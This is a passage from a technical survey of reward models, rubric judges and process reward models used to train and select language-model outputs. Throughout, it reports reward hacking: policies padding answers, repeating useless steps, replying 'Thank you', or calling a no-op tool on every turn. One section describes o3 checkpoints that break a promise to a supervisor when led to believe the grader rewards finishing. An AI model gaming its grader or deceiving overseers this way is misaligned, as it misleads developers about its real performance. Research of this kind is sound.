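Collecting new labels during training can correct some of these errors. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same after each new round of labels and that each round covers an equal part of the distance d. With k rounds, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

R = d(α − β log(d/k))

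The highest achievable gain is then k times as large as with one round. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short. New labels would also leave the α term unchanged, so optimisation would still select for random noise.

### When a policy learns to satisfy a rubric judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked this process step by step in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to check each rubric criterion. A panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the same answers but had no influence on training.

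Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many the whole panel rejected.

| Judge used in training | Field | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medical | 39%, rising to 65% |
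| Weak | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medical | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise could occur even if the judge is no less accurate than before, because judging mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits as the policy runs out of real improvements to make. But the weak judge's scores also kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

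Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion asked for. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have found more opportunities to exploit the same kinds.

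Even training with the strong judge did not ensure better answers. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, but when Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric that mostly rewards the presence of information does little to train a policy to leave anything out.

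*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this problem to adding up rubric points. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long, and one advised calling the emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters.

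The researchers found the cause by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria and awarding points only for meeting a whole group recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. A KL penalty restored the score only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning, which resembles the early stopping that Gao and colleagues observed.

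The same rubric would probably do less damage in reranking. Best-of-n could choose the most padded of the untrained model's answers, but those answers are much shorter than the ones the model wrote after training.

### Errors that stay in the weights

Training can also teach a policy to work out what its grader rewards and act on it, which is more general than learning a particular trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish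 only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and 9% of the time if it had learned the opposite. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, which suggests that training had made the model more responsive to its grader. These results come from one training run and a limited set of coding and honesty tests. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes such reward-seeking more likely. Replacing a bad scorer immediately removes its influence from a reranking system, but a trained policy may keep what it learned from that scorer until further training changes it, and a policy that has learned to seek reward from graders may adapt to the new one.

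## When does calibration matter?

A scorer is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs are correct. This is different from ranking outputs correctly, and from giving scores that mean the same thing on different prompts. Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking within each prompt, but some other uses need scores that are comparable across prompts or accurate as probabilities.

### Two scorers with opposite faults

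Suppose a policy writes four solutions to an easy problem and four to a hard one. Three of the easy solutions are correct, but only one of the hard ones is. One scorer, the "ranker", gives these scores:

| Problem | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.29, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hard | 0.99 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92 |

Another scorer, the "forecaster", gives every solution the success rate for its problem:

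| Problem | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

The ranker always picks a correct solution, while the forecaster leaves best-of-n to choose at random. Yet three common measures favour the forecaster:

| Measure | Ranker | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best-of-4 | 100% | 50% |
| Area under the ROC curve, within each problem | 1.00 | 0.50 |
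| Area under the ROC curve, all solutions pooled | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.19 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups outputs into bins by score, usually ten of equal width. It is the average gap between the mean score and the share of correct outputs in each bin, weighted by the number of outputs in the bin. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall success rate has an ECE of zero. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains that the Brier score rewards separating correct outputs from wrong ones as well as calibration. But a scorer can separate them just by scoring outputs for easy prompts higher than outputs for hard ones.

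In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scorer much like the forecaster, a linear probe trained to predict whether answers to factual questions are correct. The probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state just before it answers. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's ECE was only 0.014 on one benchmark, compared with 0.529 for the model's stated confidence. The area under the ROC curve was 0.91 when answers to different questions were pooled, but only about 0.65 among answers to the same question, because the probe had mostly learned which questions the model could answer. Picking the highest-scoring answer to each question was about as accurate as a majority vote.

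### Better selection without a lower calibration error

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* argues that better calibration improves answer selection. Its verifier, MSV, reads the internal states of all the sampled solutions together, so it can use agreement between them. The paper compares MSV with a probe that reads one solution at a time and with a process reward model of 7 billion parameters. These are the results with 16 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

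| Verifier | ECE, MATH | Best-of-16, MATH | ECE, Omni-MATH | Best-of-16, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.073 | 73.5% | 0.121 | 31.8% |
| Process reward model | 0.182 | 73.8% | 0.216 | 32.3% |
| MSV | 0.113 | 74.7% | 0.127 | 32.0% |

On both benchmarks, the verifier with the lowest ECE was the least accurate selector. The differences in accuracy are small and the probe's ECE varied a lot between training runs, so these results don't show that calibration hurts selection. But a lower ECE can't explain MSV's lead over the probe. The paper bases its claim about calibration largely on the Brier score, where MSV did better, probably because it separated correct from wrong solutions better. With 64 solutions per problem, MSV was the best selector on all five benchmarks.

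Selection can also worsen a scorer's calibration. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, and every output for them scores 0.9 and is correct 95% of the time. On the hard prompts, 10% of outputs score 0.9, and 40% of those are correct. The other 90% score 0 and are all wrong. Over all outputs, this scorer is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of those scoring 0.9 are correct and none of those scoring 0 are. But best-of-64 selects an output that scores 0.9 for nearly every hard prompt, so only about 68% of the selected answers are correct, even though nearly all of them score 0.9.

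A scorer calibrated on each prompt separately would avoid this problem, as long as the draws were independent. The effect may explain why the probe's Brier score on its selected MATH answers worsened from 0.30 with four solutions to 0.38 with 64. MSV's stayed at about 0.30. A developer who wants to show users a confidence level should therefore check calibration on selected answers.

### Thresholds, abstention and compute

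A system that can decline to answer has to decide when a score is high enough. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier that writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the solution's score is the share of critiques that judge it correct. The system abstains if the average score for its chosen answer is below a threshold. The paper's "honesty score" gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

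If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, an answer that is correct with probability p earns 2p − 1 points on average, so answering raises the expected score when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost 9 points, p would have to be above 90%. A developer can calculate the score threshold from these point values if the scores are calibrated, but otherwise needs labelled examples to find it.

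Tuning the threshold works if the scores are distorted in the same way on every prompt. It can't fix the ranker in the example above, because any threshold low enough to accept a correct easy solution would also accept all four hard ones. Rejection sampling with one threshold for all prompts has the same limitation.

A version of MSV saves computation by scoring intermediate answers while the model is still writing its solutions. It stops all the solutions as soon as one answer's score reaches a threshold. On MATH, this matched the best accuracy of the single-solution verifiers with less than half the tokens.

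Dividing a fixed number of draws between prompts can require accurate probabilities. Suppose a perfect verifier checks every draw, and each draw succeeds 50% of the time on one prompt and 10% of the time on another. The first four draws on the first prompt raise its chance of at least one success by 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 percentage points. The first draw on the second prompt adds 10 points, so the system should switch after three draws. If a scorer overestimated the second prompt's success rate as 30%, the system would switch after one draw, even though the scorer had correctly identified the harder prompt.

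### Voting with scores

Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give answer A and score 0.3 each, while one gives answer B and scores 0.8. A wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Squaring the scores keeps their order, but B then wins by 0.64 to 0.27.

Voting therefore needs scores with the right relative sizes within a prompt. Their overall scale doesn't matter, because multiplying all the scores for a prompt by the same positive number leaves the winner unchanged. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answers. The measure that best distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question also did best in weighted voting. ECE and the Brier score were worse predictors of voting performance.

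A scorer can help with voting without being trained for calibration. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, with an extra term to keep its scores near zero. With 32 solutions per problem on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, picking the highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% accuracy, a plain majority vote gave 66.6%, and a vote weighted by the verifier's scores gave 68.8%. Weighted voting also beat both alternatives on the other three benchmarks.

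Weighted voting doesn't always help. In the MSV experiments with 64 solutions, it lowered the process reward model's accuracy on all five benchmarks, and accuracy on AIME problems fell from 46.9% to 38.8%. The model's high expected calibration error (ECE) may be part of the reason, but the paper didn't test this.

### Which distortions survive in training?

The large gap between the ranker's scores on the two problems would not harm training, because policy gradient methods usually subtract the average score for each prompt. The forecaster would give the policy no training signal, despite its perfect calibration, because it gives all four solutions to each problem the same score.

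Distorted gaps between scores do affect training. After group normalisation, the ranker's scores on the easy problem become +1.18, +0.51 and −0.17 for the correct solutions and −1.52 for the wrong one. Training would slightly discourage the correct solution that scored −0.17. With true labels, all three correct solutions would get +0.58.

Score gaps between equally good answers are another distortion. The Ties test in *REWARDBENCH 2* measures them using 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. A scorer that gave "red" 4, "violet" 1 and "brown" 0 would pass the first check and fail the second.

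This test measures the relative spacing of a reward model's scores, which group-normalised training also uses. Malik and colleagues describe it as testing whether the model is well calibrated between valid answers, but it doesn't compare scores with frequencies, and its result stays the same if all the scores for a prompt are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number.

On the Ties section of the benchmark, 25 leading scorers got between 61 and 88 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 and GPT-4.1 scored 85, although Claude had the higher average over the whole benchmark. Ties scores correlated less with success in best-of-n than scores on most other sections did.

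Suppose "red" and "violet" are both correct answers, but a scorer scores "red" higher. Best-of-n will return "red" more often, but the answer will still be correct. Training on the scorer can favour "red" much more strongly. At the optimum of KL-regularised training, a score difference of 0.3 with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 makes "red" about 20 times as likely as "violet" if both were equally likely at the start. Without a KL penalty, continued training could eliminate "violet" altogether.

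### Combining rewards from different sources

When rewards are summed, their scales can decide which answer ranks first, as the earlier example of correctness and style showed. Suppose one reward measures helpfulness and the other safety, and each is 0 for an acceptable reference answer. Answer A scores 6 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, while answer B scores 1.5 for both. A has the higher total, 4 to 3, even though it scores below the reference on safety.

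*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes replacing each score r with log σ(r), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If σ(r) is the probability that an answer is good in one respect, and the two respects are independent, the sum of the logarithms is the log probability that the answer is good in both. The probability of both is 12% for A and 67% for B, so B now ranks higher.

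The transformation also makes the zero point important. Preference data determine scores only up to an added constant, and subtracting the group mean after the transformation no longer removes that constant. The paper therefore measures each score relative to a chosen reference answer to the same prompt.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine two rewards so that a model learns to give both correct answers and calibrated confidence. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is

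c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. It is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

This balance depends on the scale of the calibration term. If the penalty were doubled, the expected reward at q = p would be p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The model could then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence, for a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can create the same incentive. With the natural logarithm, a deliberately wrong answer would have a higher expected reward whenever p is below about 65%.

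They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA, removing some of the supporting paragraphs so that some questions could not be answered with certainty. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The math results come from separate training runs.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
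| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Calibration improved greatly with little change in accuracy. On six other benchmarks, the HotpotQA model still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone.

Damani and colleagues then used the stated confidence to choose among several answers from the RLCR model. Averaged over seven datasets, voting weighted by confidence was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or picking the most confident answer. They attribute the gain to calibration, but this comparison didn't vary calibration. It shows that the stated confidence is informative, which could be because it ranks answers well rather than because it is calibrated.

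RLCR also doesn't test whether a calibrated scorer is better for training, because its scorer was an exact check against the reference answer and only the policy learned to be calibrated.

### Does a calibrated scorer train a better policy?

The claim that calibration makes a scorer better for training is weakly tested. No published experiment seems to vary only a reward model's calibration before reinforcement learning. Comparing existing reward models doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that models that are well calibrated on *REWARDBENCH 2* also tend to be more accurate.

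Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest to a controlled test. They built two judges from the same 27-billion-parameter model. One used a specially trained output layer to estimate whether a solution was correct, and the other used the model's ordinary next-token probabilities. Both used the same prompt and calibration procedure. On outputs sampled during training, the first judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074 and the second 0.141.

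Training Qwen3-1.7B with the first judge raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as training with the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points. But the paper found only partial support for a hypothesis that predicted, among other things, that this judge would train a better policy than the other. The first judge also ranked solutions better at every difficulty level, so even a clear advantage in training could have come from its ranking. Both researchers work for the company that built the first judge.

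When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the first judge gave an average score of 0.28, although only 17% of solutions were correct. The policy reached 74.1% when trained with this judge and 75.3% when trained with the answer key, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the judge's overconfidence, but their training subtracted the group mean, so a uniform overestimate would have had no effect. Any harm must have come from errors in the differences between scores.

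*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) did vary calibration alone, but there calibration means correcting the running times of human solutions, which the reward compares with a program's speed. Training with eight different settings of the correction gave nearly the same results. This suggests that the reward works despite timing errors, but it is little evidence about scores that represent probabilities.

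A cleaner test would be easy to run with Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge. Their calibration step adjusts each probability using a function with two fitted parameters, which keeps the scores in the same order if the slope is positive. Researchers could train one policy on the raw probabilities and another on the adjusted ones. Best-of-n would choose the same outputs with both, so any difference between the trained policies beyond normal run-to-run variation would come from the changed gaps between scores.

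## Does a scorer that guides search well also make a good step-by-step reward?

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a system can use its scores before the solution is complete. Search uses them to choose which partial solutions the policy continues, and training can use them to reward each step. A scorer that works well in search can still ruin a policy in training, partly because training usually adds the step scores together.

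### Three meanings of a step score

A correctness score measures whether a step is right. A value score estimates the chance that a model continuing from that point will reach the right final answer. A progress score measures how much the step changes that value. People can label correctness. To estimate value, developers have a model finish the solution many times from the same point and count how often it reaches the right answer.

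Suppose the problem is "A rectangle has a perimeter of 30 and one side of 6. What is its area?", and the policy solves it half the time. The table shows invented scores for one failed attempt.

| Step | Correctness | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One side is 6 and the perimeter is 30. | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2. The diagonal squared is 36 plus the other side squared. | 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3. Two adjacent sides add up to 15, so the other side is 9. | 1 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
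| 4. The area is 6 × 9 = 56. | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| *Sum* | *3* | *1.80* | *−0.50* |

Step 1 is correct but only repeats the question, so it makes no progress. Step 2 is also correct, but it leads away from the answer and lowers the value.

A better attempt would start with step 3 and then give the area as 54. Its correctness scores add up to 2, its values to 1.90 and its progress to +0.50. The failed attempt has a higher correctness total. Its value total is slightly lower, but repeating step 1 would make it higher. Progress scores avoid this problem because they always add up to the final value minus the starting value, however many steps the solution has.

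### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions. The policy writes several next steps for each one, the scorer rates the results, and the search keeps the highest-rated and repeats. All the partial solutions it compares have the same number of steps, so none gains an advantage from having an extra step.

Value scores can still mislead a search with a small beam. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example with two partial solutions, where the latest step lowers the first one's chance of success by 5 percentage points and raises the second one's by 20. If the first started at 55% and the second at 20%, their values become 50% and 40%. A search by value ranks the first higher, although its latest step was a mistake and the second is improving. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank steps by value plus a multiple of progress.

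### Small errors can compound during search

A system can sample one step at a time instead of keeping the best partial solutions, multiplying the probability of each possible next step by the value of the text it would lead to. With exact values, the complete outputs follow the target distribution exactly, for example the original model's distribution restricted to correct answers. If the target makes each of 20 steps twice as likely as the original model does, rejection sampling on complete outputs could need about a million draws (2^20), while step-by-step sampling needs about two per step.

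But learned values are only approximate. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors can build up. In its first example, a model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. A string is correct if it contains no *c*. The scorer is exact, except that it slightly overrates any text that ends in *a*.

If the scorer overrates such texts by 10%, the system writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a short string. But the largest difference between the actual and intended probabilities of any set of outputs is about 19 percentage points for strings of 100 letters, 55 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000. Every string is still correct, so the error harms variety but not accuracy.

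In the second example, quality does fall. The model writes random 0s and 1s, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target distribution, which balances reward against a KL penalty, has 73% 1s. The scorer gives the correct value one step late, so each score doesn't reflect the digit just written. All its estimates are within a factor of two of the truth, but they provide no guidance, and the guided model still writes 1 only half of the time.

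Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error in the output distribution doesn't grow with length if the step scores are consistent with one another, meaning that they are the exact values for some slightly different final reward. A scorer that learns each value separately isn't guaranteed to be consistent in this way.

### What backtracking repairs

A late score is useless for choosing the current step, but it shows whether the previous one was good. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in a method called VGB, which can delete steps as well as add them. From the current text, VGB makes one of two kinds of move:

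- add a next step, with a weight equal to that step's probability under the original model times the estimated value of the longer text
- delete the latest step, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current text

VGB also stays where it is half of the time, for technical reasons. In the example with the late scorer, when VGB moves, it deletes a 0 with probability 65% and a 1 with probability 41%. The text therefore gains 1s even though the scorer never helps choose the next digit.

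The weights make the process behave like a random walk on a tree of partial texts. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a text and its one-step extension at a rate proportional to the extension's original probability times its score. A complete output has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its original probability times its own score. Errors in the scores of partial texts affect how long the walk takes but not the final proportions.

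This guarantee requires exact scores for complete outputs. Without them, VGB can't reach the intended distribution, but errors still don't grow with length as they do in one-way generation. The method is also slow, because the proven number of moves needed to obtain a complete output grows with the cube of the number of steps, or with the square after a known improvement. This may be practical for 20 long steps, but not for thousands of single tokens.

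The experiments used small tasks. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the intended distribution of lengths better than one-way generation, with an error of 70 against 92. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and the number of distinct test cases. VGB also produced more coherent sentences when the model had to avoid the letter e. None of the tasks involved mathematical reasoning, so the benefit for long solutions remains largely theoretical.

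### One kind of scorer in both uses

Setlur and colleagues tested progress scores in both search and reinforcement learning. They measured progress with a second model, the "prover", which finishes the solution from each point. If the prover were the policy itself, its progress scores would add nothing to training, because a policy gradient already credits each step with its effect on the policy's chance of success.

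A very strong prover doesn't give useful step rewards either, because it can solve the problem from almost any step, so its progress scores are all near zero. When the researchers used a strong prover's value scores as rewards, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover rarely succeeds from any step, so its scores also fail to separate good steps from bad ones.

One way to make a moderately stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. Suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 5% to 15%, a gain of 10 points. With four attempts, the chance rises from 19% to 48%, so the measured progress is 29 points, almost three times as large as the policy's own gain. With 32 attempts, it rises from 80.6% to 99.4%, or only about 19 points. On an easier problem, where the step raises the policy's chance from 40%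 to 60%, the measured progress is 10 points with four attempts and practically zero with 32.

Their theorem similarly shows that training improves the policy faster when the prover's progress scores vary more between the policy's possible steps, as long as the prover and the policy don't disagree too much about which steps are good.

The researchers used Gemma models fine-tuned on MATH. They ran the search experiments with the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter models, and the training experiments with only the 2 and 9 billion parameter ones.

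| Use of progress scores | Compared with | Gain in accuracy | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Reranking complete solutions with an outcome scorer | More than 8% | 1.5 to 5 times less computation |
| Reinforcement learning | Training on outcome rewards only | More than 6% | 5 to 6 times fewer samples |

The search combined progress with value and chose the final answer by predicted correctness, while training added progress to the outcome reward. Training also credited each step only with its own progress, so a policy could not gain reward by repeating a step that made no progress.

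This is the best evidence that one kind of step score can serve both search and training, but the best prover depended on the use. For the 2-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter prover worked best in search and the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best in training, so a developer who picked the prover by its search results would have picked the wrong one for training. The training experiments started from policies that had received extra fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference.

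### Adding up scores rewards extra steps

Before this, attempts to train on step scores had mostly given disappointing results. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) investigated why reward models that work well at inference time can fail in training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct using PPO, with a reward for correct final answers plus a learned reward. They trained their process reward model on automatic labels, which marked a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer.

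| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.6% |
| Plus summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Plus clipping and differences | 31.4% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because training already had access to the exact result the model was predicting. The summed step scores greatly reduced accuracy. The 11.2% comes from the first of five epochs because accuracy fell further in later ones.

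The policy had learned to write many short, useless steps. In one solution, the scorer gave 0.98 to a step that was only an instruction to understand the pattern. Later steps were just one word or an emoji, and their scores fell to between 0.1 and 0.2. But even a low positive score adds to the total, which reached 146 for this solution, while a correct final answer was worth only 5.

Clipping replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold. With η at 0.9, the correctness scores in the rectangle example become 0, 0, 0 and −0.9. Extra correct steps then add no reward, and the failed attempt scores below the successful one.

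The second fix subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and gives the last step no learned reward. From any step onwards, these differences add up to that step's own score, so later repetition can't increase its credit. Progress instead subtracts the previous step's score from the current one, but both methods prevent the total from growing with length.

With both fixes, the policy finished 0.9 points ahead of one trained on correct answers alone, which could be chance for a single model. But adding the step scores also improved nearly every accuracy measure for five other Qwen models. The fixes therefore turned a harmful reward into a slightly useful one without changing the scorer.

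The same problem appeared in later work. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent that made slides by calling tools over many turns earned a reward of 0.01 for each successful call. One tool only reviewed the slides and always reported success. After 1,000 training steps, the agent called it on all 35 turns and produced no slides. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques raised its process reward by repeating the same critique, while its outcome reward fell.

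### Taking the lowest score

People who rerank solutions with a process reward model often judge each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil the answer. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to training. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation that gives lower scores more weight.

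One of their examples is a wrong solution with three planning steps followed by six steps of working. The scorer rated the planning steps highly and correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps. When the scores were summed, the planning steps received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six working steps received negative credits, including two that the scorer had rated positively. Training on these credits teaches the policy to plan without solving anything. With the smooth minimum, all nine credits were negative, and the largest penalty fell on the first wrong step.

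The scorer worked well for reranking. With 1,024 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it raised accuracy on MATH from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. The researchers then used the same scorer to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
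| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Summed step scores, at step 80 | About 30% |
| Correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Lowest step score | 49.3% |
| Lowest step score, plus correct answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25. Training with the minimum score reached the same accuracy as training on correct answers in about 30% as many steps, but it too collapsed into reward hacking, at step 270. The table doesn't show this later collapse because it reports the best saved checkpoint of every run except the summed one.

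The lead in the last row is also less secure than it looks, because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a small competition benchmark on which the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three averaged between 45% and 46%. The mixed reward had a broader lead for the two other models the researchers trained.

In the later collapse, the policy instead wrote replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and the scorer rated them highly. The scorer processes a solution from left to right, so its scores can't reflect that no further steps will follow. Taking the minimum score doesn't help, because a single harmless sentence contains no wrong step. In the rectangle example, an attempt that stopped after step 1 would have a perfect minimum correctness score.

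Reranking rarely exposes this weakness because an untrained policy seldom answers a maths problem with "Thank you". In training, checking a tenth of the final answers was enough to prevent this collapse. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy instead began to write long, repetitive solutions whose final answers the verifier still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

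### Failures without any addition

A reward that uses a single step score should be safe if summing were the only problem. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two process reward models this way. For Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, the reward was the last step's score. For Qwen's model, which looks for the first error, it was the lowest step score. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, without rewarding correct answers.

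With Skywork's model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step.

To see what Skywork's model was rewarding, the researchers had another language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward on new problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased. So 43% of the gain depended on style. The other 57% isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy barely changed.

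Qwen's model, which failed more completely, had done better in tests on fixed outputs. When the researchers inserted a false assumption into a solution, Qwen's average score fell by 0.78, while the average from a larger version of Skywork's model fell by only 0.15. They also searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, such a string raised the small Skywork model's score from 0.31 to 0.92 but slightly lowered the score from Qwen's. None of these tests included the strategy of writing almost nothing.

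The experiment was a severe test because AIME problems are very hard for a policy of this size. The policy produced few correct solutions for training to reinforce. Stronger policies trained on easier problems might learn useful reasoning before they learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses, as happened in the first 270 steps of Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

If training on the sum of step scores fails, researchers can rerun it with the minimum or the last score instead, changing nothing else. If the failure disappears, adding the scores was the main cause. If it remains, the scorer itself rewards bad solutions.

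| Failure | Main cause | What helped or should help |
|---|---|---|
| Many correct but useless steps | Addition | Clipping, differences or the minimum |
| Planning without solving | Addition | The minimum |
| Empty or irrelevant replies | Scorer | Checking some final answers |
| Fluent but wrong reasoning | Scorer | A better scorer or checks of final answers |

Cheng and colleagues also found a failure caused by the baseline subtracted from each step's reward, rather than by the addition or the scorer. In one version of their method, this baseline penalised solutions with many steps. The policy therefore put everything into one very long step, which left the scorer with no separate steps to judge. Calculating the baseline per token fixed this.

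### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

The outcome verifier gives no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only in this case. When some attempts succeed and others fail, the method is ordinary GRPO with rewards for correct answers. When all fail, it adds each step's score to all later ones and normalises these sums across all steps in the group.

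They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and compared this rule with using step scores on every problem. They also tried judging a solution by the product of its step scores.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% |
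| Summed step scores, always | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Summed step scores, only when all attempts fail | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |

With the restriction, training on the sum or product of step scores roughly matched or beat training on correct answers alone. The restriction still left the step scores plenty of influence, since about 46% of MATH problems produced no correct attempt before training. Without the restriction, both did worse, especially the product. The product's poor result also suggests a problem with the scorer, because step scores lie between 0 and 1, so adding a step can't raise their product.

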